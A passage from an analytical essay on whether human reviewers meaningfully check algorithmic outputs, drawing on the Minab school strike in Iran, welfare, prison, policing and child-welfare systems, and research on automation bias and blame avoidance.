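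These figures leave out breaks, second opinions and cases that need much more than half an hour. They also count only the final approval. A commander who confirms a target in 20 seconds may be doing nothing wrong if an analyst has already spent two days establishing who the target is, just as a minister can rely on an official who has studied the file. The Israeli military's account implies that analysts did this earlier work. But according to the officers, nobody had to look at the raw intelligence, so those 20 seconds may have been the only human review some targets got.

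Militaries can have good reasons to hurry. A missile launcher can move, and a delay may lead to the deaths of an army's own soldiers or civilians. But not every target is equally urgent. A building that has been on a target list for years will still be there tomorrow, so spending an extra hour checking it carries very little risk.

### A thousand targets in one day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of over 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

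American planners used the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and recommends targets to military staff. It also contains Anthropic's language model Claude, which the Pentagon was reportedly still using while it looked for a replacement. Defense One (2026) points out that Claude was only one part of the system. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

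These drafts make disagreement harder, because an officer who wants to reject a target has to notice something that the written legal case leaves out.

Maven also lets the military do the work with far fewer people. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says that in earlier exercises 20 soldiers using Maven completed tasks that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes a military ideal of "a thousand decisions", meaning 1,000 objects identified as friend or foe within an hour. At that rate, 2,000 people could give each decision two hours of human work, while 20 people could give it 72 seconds. Both claims are loosely sourced, and the 2,000 people surely did much besides checking targets. But some of them would have noticed mistakes while doing other work, and a single approval at the end doesn't replace those extra checks.

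There seems to be no public figure for how long officers spent reviewing each target in Iran. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one strike every 86 seconds, but each review may have taken longer, since many officers could have worked at the same time and prepared targets before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His statement establishes who had formal authority, but not how closely they reviewed each target.

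Former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). One of them, Steven Feldstein, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By November, nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. If Feldstein is right, slower reviews would have harmed the United States less than its commanders supposed.

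### The school in Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that identifies civilian victims by name, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian authorities put the number at 175. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, and its building had once been inside the compound. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016.

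The earliest explanation was that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch (2026) relayed in March. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a target list that people had maintained for decades, with human reviewers checking a target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

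An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder reports that the analyst's note went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the database still listed the school as a military facility. In a 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine's office complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target, and asked what procedure analysts have for raising concerns.

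NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a longer Bloomberg investigation, published in September, that attributed a larger role to AI. More than two dozen current and former officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming attack, given in the last days of February, had shortened the time for finalising targets. They also blamed cuts to the teams that protect civilians and an overreliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* reports Palantir's reply that it was not responsible for the underlying intelligence and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error.

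The two explanations are fairly compatible. Maven could recommend the school because the record listed it as a military site, and officers who trusted Maven had less reason to question the record. Palantir may be right that its software worked properly on false information. The officials who spoke to Semafor may also be right about where the mistake began, but that doesn't explain why nobody caught it. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at only about 60 per cent, but poor recognition doesn't seem to have caused this mistake, since the building was where the record said it was but had become a school.

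Maven's effect on the outcome is uncertain. The military had listed the site as a Guard Corps facility for years, and officers working without Maven might have approved it too. But they could hardly have prepared 1,000 targets so quickly, and with a shorter list they would have had more time for each one. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

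A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different account on 17 September. It said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on an old record, since a report of a commander's location would normally be recent. Both accounts could be true if officers had a new report about a commander and an old record that described the building as part of a base.

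The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. It considered the United States more than negligent because the country knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway. Recklessness doesn't require intent, so President Trump's statement in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose doesn't rule it out. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

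### Why a longer check could have missed the school

Suppose an officer had half an hour to review the school as a target. The main database lists it as a military facility, and the coordinates match the entry. The naval base next door is real, and Just Security notes that it was a lawful target. The draft legal justification looks sound because it follows from the database entry. After careful work, the officer approves the strike. The officer would have rejected the target if the database had described a school, so this approval isn't a rubber stamp.

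The officer could learn that the entry was false only by checking something outside the database, much as a Robodebt reviewer needed payslips to spot a false debt.

Adding reviewers also doesn't help if they all consult the same source. If three officers each independently miss 20 per cent of mistakes, only 0.8 per cent get past all three. But if they all rely on the same database, all three will miss a false entry in it, and the second and third approvals add nothing. This would explain how the military could keep revalidating the school for years.

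An officer needs fresh evidence to catch this kind of mistake. According to a person who spoke to The Intercept (2026), a fuller check compares the record with other intelligence and examines the site and nearby civilians in as close to real time as possible. In Minab, even a modest search might have caught the mistake. The school had its own website, and NDTV mentions a commercial satellite image from 2018 that showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images in which the school did not appear. That report is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image unless the military's images were less clear or slightly older than reported.

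An officer would have needed a few minutes to find the website and catch the mistake, so 20 seconds would not have been enough. Half an hour would have been, but the officer would also have needed some reason to doubt that the building was part of the base.

Software could supply the reason. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt officers to get a newer image, so it argues that the error was preventable. The extra work would be manageable. If 200 of 1,000 targets had old records and each new look took an hour, 25 officers could finish in one eight-hour shift. But a warning is useful only if officers act on it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that three sources told CNN the military had ignored repeated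 warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". If the sources are right, some officers did not meet the fourth condition, the willingness to disagree.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Fakti reports that Palantir has built tools to find gaps that human reviewers missed. This is a sensible use of software, because comparing thousands of records with recent images is dull work that tired people do badly. The tools will help only if they draw on evidence from outside the main database. A hurried officer may also treat a second machine's "verified" as a reason to skip the check, a kind of deference that researchers have studied in security settings.

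### Whether a human approved it

In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. According to Lawfare, a general from outside the chain of command involved was leading the Pentagon's inquiry. In early July the administration still had not released the findings or directly accepted blame, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

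The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Cooper had said much the same about the whole campaign. Petraeus is probably right, but his description would fit both an officer who read the file for half an hour and one who clicked "approve" after 20 seconds.

In November Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting in the Iran war, though she wanted to know for certain, according to *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency. Her doubt is hard to reconcile with Cooper's statement that AI systems had helped his staff process intelligence. The same month, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed what legislators should ask the Defense Department about its use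 of AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

Witnesses had already raised the problem on 16 September at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gave the subject as the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. According to the testimony, an approval button doesn't demonstrate control on its own. To find out whether anyone had control over the strike on Minab, Congress would need to know how old the newest image on the approving officer's screen was, and how many other targets that officer approved the same day.

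## How to tell honest agreement from a rubber stamp

A high agreement rate alone doesn't show how carefully caseworkers check the software's outputs, because the rate also depends on how good the software is. If a benefits office announces that its caseworkers approved 95 per cent of outputs last year, they may be approving almost anything, or the software may almost always be right.

### Two more useful rates

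To choose between these accounts, the office needs two other figures. The error-catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false-override rate is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer overrides. If p is the share of outputs that are right, c the error-catch rate and f the false-override rate, then

agreement rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Here are four invented reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, 950 of them right and 50 wrong:

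| Reviewer | Error-catch rate | False-override rate | Agreement rate | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 |
| Fairly careful | 60% | 2% | 95.1% | 39 |
| Overrides 49 files at random | 4.9% | 4.9% | 95.1% | about 94 |
| Rubber stamp | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 |

The first three reviewers have almost the same agreement rate, although one removes every mistake and another nearly doubles the number of mistakes. The rubber stamp is easy to spot here, but an official could look diligent by overriding a few files at random.

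Review adds information only if the reviewer overrides a larger share of wrong decisions than of correct ones. The random reviewer overrides the same share of both, so an override of Marsh's refusal would be no evidence of whether the refusal was wrong.

Reducing the number of mistakes is harder. The software in this example produces 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so the error-catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false-override rate. The fairly careful reviewer's error-catch rate is 30 times their false-override rate, but mistakes fall only from 50 to 39. An office might reasonably accept more mistakes overall if the overrides saved people from wrongful refusals and the new mistakes were small overpayments.

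The agreement rate still has one use. It puts an upper limit on how many errors reviewers could have caught, because catching an error means overriding the software. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and caseworkers override 1 per cent, they have caught at most a fifth of its errors, however carefully they read the files. But the office can work this out only if it has an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong.

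### How to measure them

The obvious method is for the office to take a random sample of last year's files, get the payslips and work out what each claimant should have received. It would need a large sample, because 1,000 files would contain only about 50 wrong outputs. If caseworkers had caught 30 of those, the true share of errors they catch could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. Appeals provide the right answers with less work, but the errors in appealed cases may be harder or easier to spot than the rest.

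A manager can plant extra wrong outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. For example, they could move a claimant's overdue wages into the wrong month, count how many caseworkers notice, and stop the letters before they go out. But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, and caseworkers may check harder if they know about the test. In some jobs, showing officials false outputs in live cases would also be indefensible. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, say this of child protection, and add that staff may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse.

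Another option is to have a second official decide the same case without seeing the algorithm's output. If this official gets 10 per cent of cases wrong, they will disagree with 45 of the 50 wrong outputs but also with 95 of the 950 right ones, and somebody will have to settle all 140 disputes. Two officials who rely on the same false record may also agree on the wrong answer, as the reviewers of the school in Minab seem to have done.

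A system fault sometimes creates a natural experiment. Officials see wrong outputs for a while, and researchers later calculate what the outputs should have been. This comes closest to a direct test for rubber-stamping, because officials receive similar cases with different outputs. Such faults are probably common, but agencies seldom publicise them.

### Polish job centres

Poland's job centres began using a rule-based system in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third of people were put in the third profile and could get hardly any help in practice. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software calculated a profile, and the counsellor could change it. Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to labour ministry figures in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's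 *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

That is not reassuring, because many of the staff thought the software was no good. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. So a counsellor could accept a profile without believing in it. Counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool, attributes the quality of staff oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

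Counsellors knew they could disagree, since 49.3 per cent of them had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor profiled each of them once, a change rate of 0.58 per cent would mean between one and two changes per counsellor.

The official count also leaves out some of the counsellors' influence. Counsellors had to fit what people told them into preset answers, and the 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor described ticking "too much competition" when employers wouldn't hire someone without an address. Counsellors could influence a result through the answers they chose, much as Australian aged care assessors can, and the ministry would still count them as agreeing with the software.

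Nobody can calculate from these figures what share of errors counsellors caught, because nobody established which profile was right for each person. The ministry had tuned the scoring to put about 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. In 2015 it changed the targets to 70 per cent and 15 per cent, and expected this to affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, though their needs had not changed. If each person had one right profile, at least one version of the scoring must have been wrong for 5 per cent of people or more. By changing 0.58 per cent of profiles, counsellors could have corrected at most about 12 per cent of that version's errors. This maximum would be much higher if they made more changes in other years, as they may have, although the share seems to have stayed below 4 per cent. The government decided to scrap the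 system by the end of 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against it.

### Catalan prisons

RisCanvi, a system used in Catalan prisons, estimates risks such as a prisoner reoffending or becoming violent inside. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter their answers on preset risk factors. About 100 "validators" then decide whether the resulting risk level fits the prisoner. Jordi Camps, a justice department official, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). His figure is a spoken estimate, so it deserves less weight than the Polish count.

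In an official 2014 study of RisCanvi, 77 per cent of the prisoners who reoffended had a medium or high rating, and 57 per cent of those who didn't reoffend had a low one. (AlgorithmWatch describes the 77 per cent as the share of higher-rated prisoners who reoffended, but it also reports that 82 per cent of predictions of reoffending were wrong, so that share must be 18 per cent.) Together these figures imply that about 11 per cent of the prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, roughly 25 would have had a low rating but reoffended, and roughly 383 would have had a higher rating but not reoffended.

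It is fairer to judge validators over many cases, by checking whether the prisoners they moved up reoffended more often than prisoners with the same score whom they left alone. It would be unfair to count all 408 ratings as errors and conclude that validators who changed 50 of them caught at most 12 per cent. A prisoner with a 30 per cent chance of reoffending should get a higher rating than one with a 3 per cent chance, but will still probably not reoffend. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a similar distinction between diagnosis, where people could in principle know the answer, and forecasting, where humans and machines will both sometimes be wrong.

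Even that comparison works only for prisoners who are released. If a validator raises a man's rating and the prison keeps him inside, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, says that the only detailed official study used 410 prisoners, all granted temporary release in 2010. The arithmetic above implies that only about 45 of them reoffended.

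More recently, Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) tested the algorithm's estimates of five risks against recorded incidents. To learn about the validators, someone would have to match results like these with the validators' changes.

An agreement rate also leaves out people who had no valid assessment to review. Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79 per cent had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025). Validators could have agreed with RisCanvi for good reasons every time without protecting anyone in that group.

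### Spanish police

Police in Spain use VioGén to estimate the danger to a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, the system produces a score, and the score determines the protection she gets, from an occasional discreet check to a guard at her house. Officers can raise the score if they think she is in more danger. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*.

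Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure, which may come from the earlier study, and concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the 95 per cent. Officers who raise 50 of every 1,000 scores could be raising exactly the 50 that were too low, but if 200 were too low, they would be missing at least three-quarters of them.

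Eticas found that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked, according to a text reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A heavy workload doesn't make the scores more accurate, so if overworked officers get similar cases to other officers, they must be accepting some scores they would otherwise have raised. This kind of comparison is useful because it doesn't require knowing the right score for any particular woman. Eticas warns that its sample of victims and lawyers isn't representative, so the finding needs checking against police records.

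That would require the government's help. Eticas has offered a free, confidential audit several times since 2018 without result. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times article, says the government has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm and has not published comprehensive data on how well it works.

Even full records would be hard to interpret, because protection affects whether a woman is attacked. If an officer raises a woman's score, police guard her house, and nobody attacks her, the officer may have been overcautious or may have saved her life. Low scores are easier to learn from, since an attack on a woman with little protection at least suggests that her score was too low.

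### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence here that officials can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault created a natural experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the hotline workers who decide whether the county should investigate a call about possible child abuse or neglect.

From August 2016, these workers saw a score from 1 to 20 on most calls. A machine-learning system calculated it from county records. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home, and another estimated the chance of a further call. The system displayed the highest score that either model gave any child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, the case was labeled "mandatory", but a worker could still decide against an investigation with a supervisor's approval.

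The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the scores left out parts of a family's history. The researchers recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some cases had a mandatory label by mistake and others were missing one they should have had.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all labelled cases, but only 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. They therefore overrode 43 per cent of wrong labels (the error-catch rate), compared with 34 per cent of all labels. The share of correct labels they overrode (the false-override rate) must have been below 34 per cent. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, for example, it would have been 31 per cent. So the workers did add information, though the gap between the two rates is modest.

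Allegheny's false-override rate of around 30 per cent would be alarming in a benefits office. But it is hard to call these overrides mistakes, because workers had to weigh the score alongside what the caller had said, any recent investigations and how many cases the county could handle.

Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Reviewers who blindly followed the score would have treated both groups alike. When a case should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

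Investigators' findings from their visits support this. Among investigations with a score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those where the score had been too low and in 15 per cent of the rest. These findings are better evidence than agreement with a recalculated score, although they cover only the families whom workers chose to investigate.

Workers who simply ignored the tool would also have looked good at resisting its errors, but these workers' decisions changed when it arrived. Before then, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of such cases, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45 per cent. It is a little puzzling that the tool had this effect if a score that was far too low made no difference in the same kind of case. Perhaps its arrival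 prompted workers to look harder at the records, whatever the score. We can't tell from the study, because it covers past decisions in one county and nobody varied how the tool worked.

The workers could also protect a child just as well without noticing that a score was wrong. They had the call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history. A worker alarmed by either would have ordered an investigation anyway.

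It is unclear how widely this applies. Many of the errors were mild, and some apparent errors arose because information about the adults in a case changed after the call. These workers had also learned to assess families before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool in place would do as well. The county could find out by repeating the study with newer staff.

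Reviewers who catch errors in one direction may still miss them in the other. In Allegheny, workers responded clearly to scores that were too high only when those scores were at the very top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study from Maryland, where people had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh by mistake, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

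Marsh's office should therefore measure wrongful refusals separately from overpayments. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong outputs were overpayments and 20 were wrongful refusals. The fairly careful reviewer, who catches 60 per cent of errors, could have caught all 30 overpayments and missed all 20 refusals, including hers.

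## Why reviewers defer and what makes them check

The fourth condition for real authority is willingness to disagree. Marsh's caseworker may lack it despite having the power, the records and the time to correct the refusal. Researchers usually attribute this unwillingness to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence.

A widely cited 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. On this account, a caseworker with a full queue gives the least attention to whatever rarely goes wrong. It is less clear how well that explanation carries over from pilots to officials who decide cases.

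### Following advice that fits

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and asked them about things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

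Officials may resist advice for bad reasons as well as good ones. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers short descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes, and the officers chose where to help close off the area. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, but not ones that went against it. This protects the public from a faulty system if the officers' intuition is sound, but a better system won't correct their intuition if it is wrong.

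Selten and colleagues cite an earlier test by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who also found no automation bias. Participants judged teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in one experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A caseworker who already suspects people like Marsh of hiding income could similarly accept a refusal in her case but question the same output for someone else.

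The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a much larger test. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

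About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it just as much as the second group followed the fair one. Professionals working alone preferred women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women.

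The participants deferred little to the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject useful advice because a machine gave it. But a reviewer who follows the AI's grades 55 times in 100 still passes on some of its bias, despite disagreeing with it often, because the five choices beyond an even split all favour the applicants it graded higher.

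The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override, which seems reasonable, since their employers may never have told them what the override is for.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

An agency that gets its reviewers to disagree with an algorithm more often could easily end up with worse decisions. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm there predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial and recommends release or detention, but judges often override it.

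Comparing the judges with the algorithm raises the same problem as in the Catalan prisons, since nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, which shows how such people behave, and the researchers extrapolated from them to the defendants nobody had released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges were marked down for releasing the wrong people but not for being lenient. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, they compared that group with the 80 per cent whom the algorithm rated safest.

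Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random when they overrode it. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, so human review can add something. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a chief judge couldn't have identified them from override rates alone. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less accurate judges also overreacted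 by detaining more of the other defendants who looked low-risk.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews earlier research and concludes that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. Much of this evidence concerns predictions, though, and a caseworker who overrides Marsh's refusal after reading the payslip has a much easier task than a bail judge. Even for predictions, the results vary. Hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong labels more often than right ones.

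### Trust in a system that is usually right

Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a caseworker has less reason to check a system with a good record. Spatola reports that in his own research, people came to rely more over time on systems that simply gave them the answer, and missed even obvious mistakes when those systems later made them. His article gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to say how big the effect was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

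Trusting a good system usually improves decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to clinical cases, both unaided and with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the model. Corrections outnumbered new errors by nearly five to one, which implies roughly 110 corrections and a little over 20 new errors. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only about 65 per cent of the time.

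People also trust a system because someone tells them it is good. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They did so 23 per cent of the time. Participants who were told that the AI had been extensively tested changed their answer less than two percentage points more often than those told it was still being tested.

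Knowledge of AI mattered more. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Those with the lowest scores switched to the AI's answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with middle scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

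These rates are at best a rough measure of automation bias, because they include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 out of five pictures right when guessing would have given them 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice.

If the curve is right, a short training course could make wary officials overconfident. This is speculative, because nobody in the experiment was trained in AI, and people who know a lot about it probably differ in other ways. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. The cadets changed their answers much less often and paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was than to whether it was a human or a machine, which is what a good course would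 teach. The paper suggests the cadets' training as a possible cause but didn't test it.

A manager could also plant errors so that caseworkers encounter them more often. Suppose the software gets one claim in 500 wrong and a caseworker handles 40 claims an hour. The caseworker then encounters an error about once every 12.5 hours of work. If the manager plants an additional error in every 100 claims, the caseworker encounters one about every two hours. This might keep caseworkers alert, or it might make them suspicious of correct outputs. No experiment seems to show whether officials catch more real errors as a result.

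### Tiredness and volume

The evidence is mixed on whether tired and overloaded reviewers defer more. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks may have increased over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, finds conflicting earlier results on time pressure and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder pictures, where they could see less of the aircraft or had less time. But the harder pictures always came in the second half, so boredom could explain some of the difference. A tentative finding closer to the case of a benefits office is that Spanish police officers raised VioGén's scores less often when they felt overworked.

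The Mechanical Turk studies may be more useful here than their critics think. The critics object that participants earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if they get a stranger's case wrong, but a caseworker with a quota of 40 claims an hour is in much the same position. The experts who resisted automation bias in other studies were doing a task they cared about, presumably without a manager counting their decisions.

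Nobody seems to have run a trial in which an office gives a random half of its reviewers fewer claims and compares how many errors each half catches. Cutting the load from 40 claims an hour to 20 doubles the cost of review, and without such a trial an agency can't know how many more errors this would catch. If caseworkers approve refusals because they trust the software or fear the consequences of an override, they may spend the extra 90 seconds per claim on something else.

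### Fear of blame

A caseworker may be fairly sure that Marsh's refusal is wrong and still approve it, because the blame for a mistake depends on who seems to have made it. Overriding the software and paying someone who wasn't entitled would be the caseworker's own mistake, whereas a wrong refusal that the caseworker approved would have started with the software.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong override costs the caseworker 10 units of trouble and a wrong approval costs 2. A caseworker who thinks the refusal is wrong with probability q expects 10(1 − q) units of trouble from overriding and 2q from approving. Overriding is the safer choice only if

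q > 10 / (10 + 2) ≈ 83 per cent

so a caseworker who is 70 per cent sure that the office is about to wrong Marsh will approve the refusal. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) separates the effect of advice from the effect of information. Judges in Kentucky could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, but did not change how risk was predicted. Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50 per cent, so the judges were not using the tool only for information.

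Some of that rise occurred because the policy also told judges to consider the predictions, which they had been doing in only about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. She attributes this to judges being able to share the blame if they release someone on the tool's advice and it goes wrong. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the judges may also have read the recommendation as an instruction.

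In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped its risk tool from ever recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) finds that officers' releases then fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice, and officers in that position soon learn that disagreeing is a waste of effort. Albright cautions that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

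The Intercept (2020) reports that ICE's New York office departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1 per cent of the time after 2017. According to a lawsuit against the agency, immigration judges later released about 40 per cent of the detainees on bond. The judges may have had better evidence by then, but the gap is too large for that to be the only reason.

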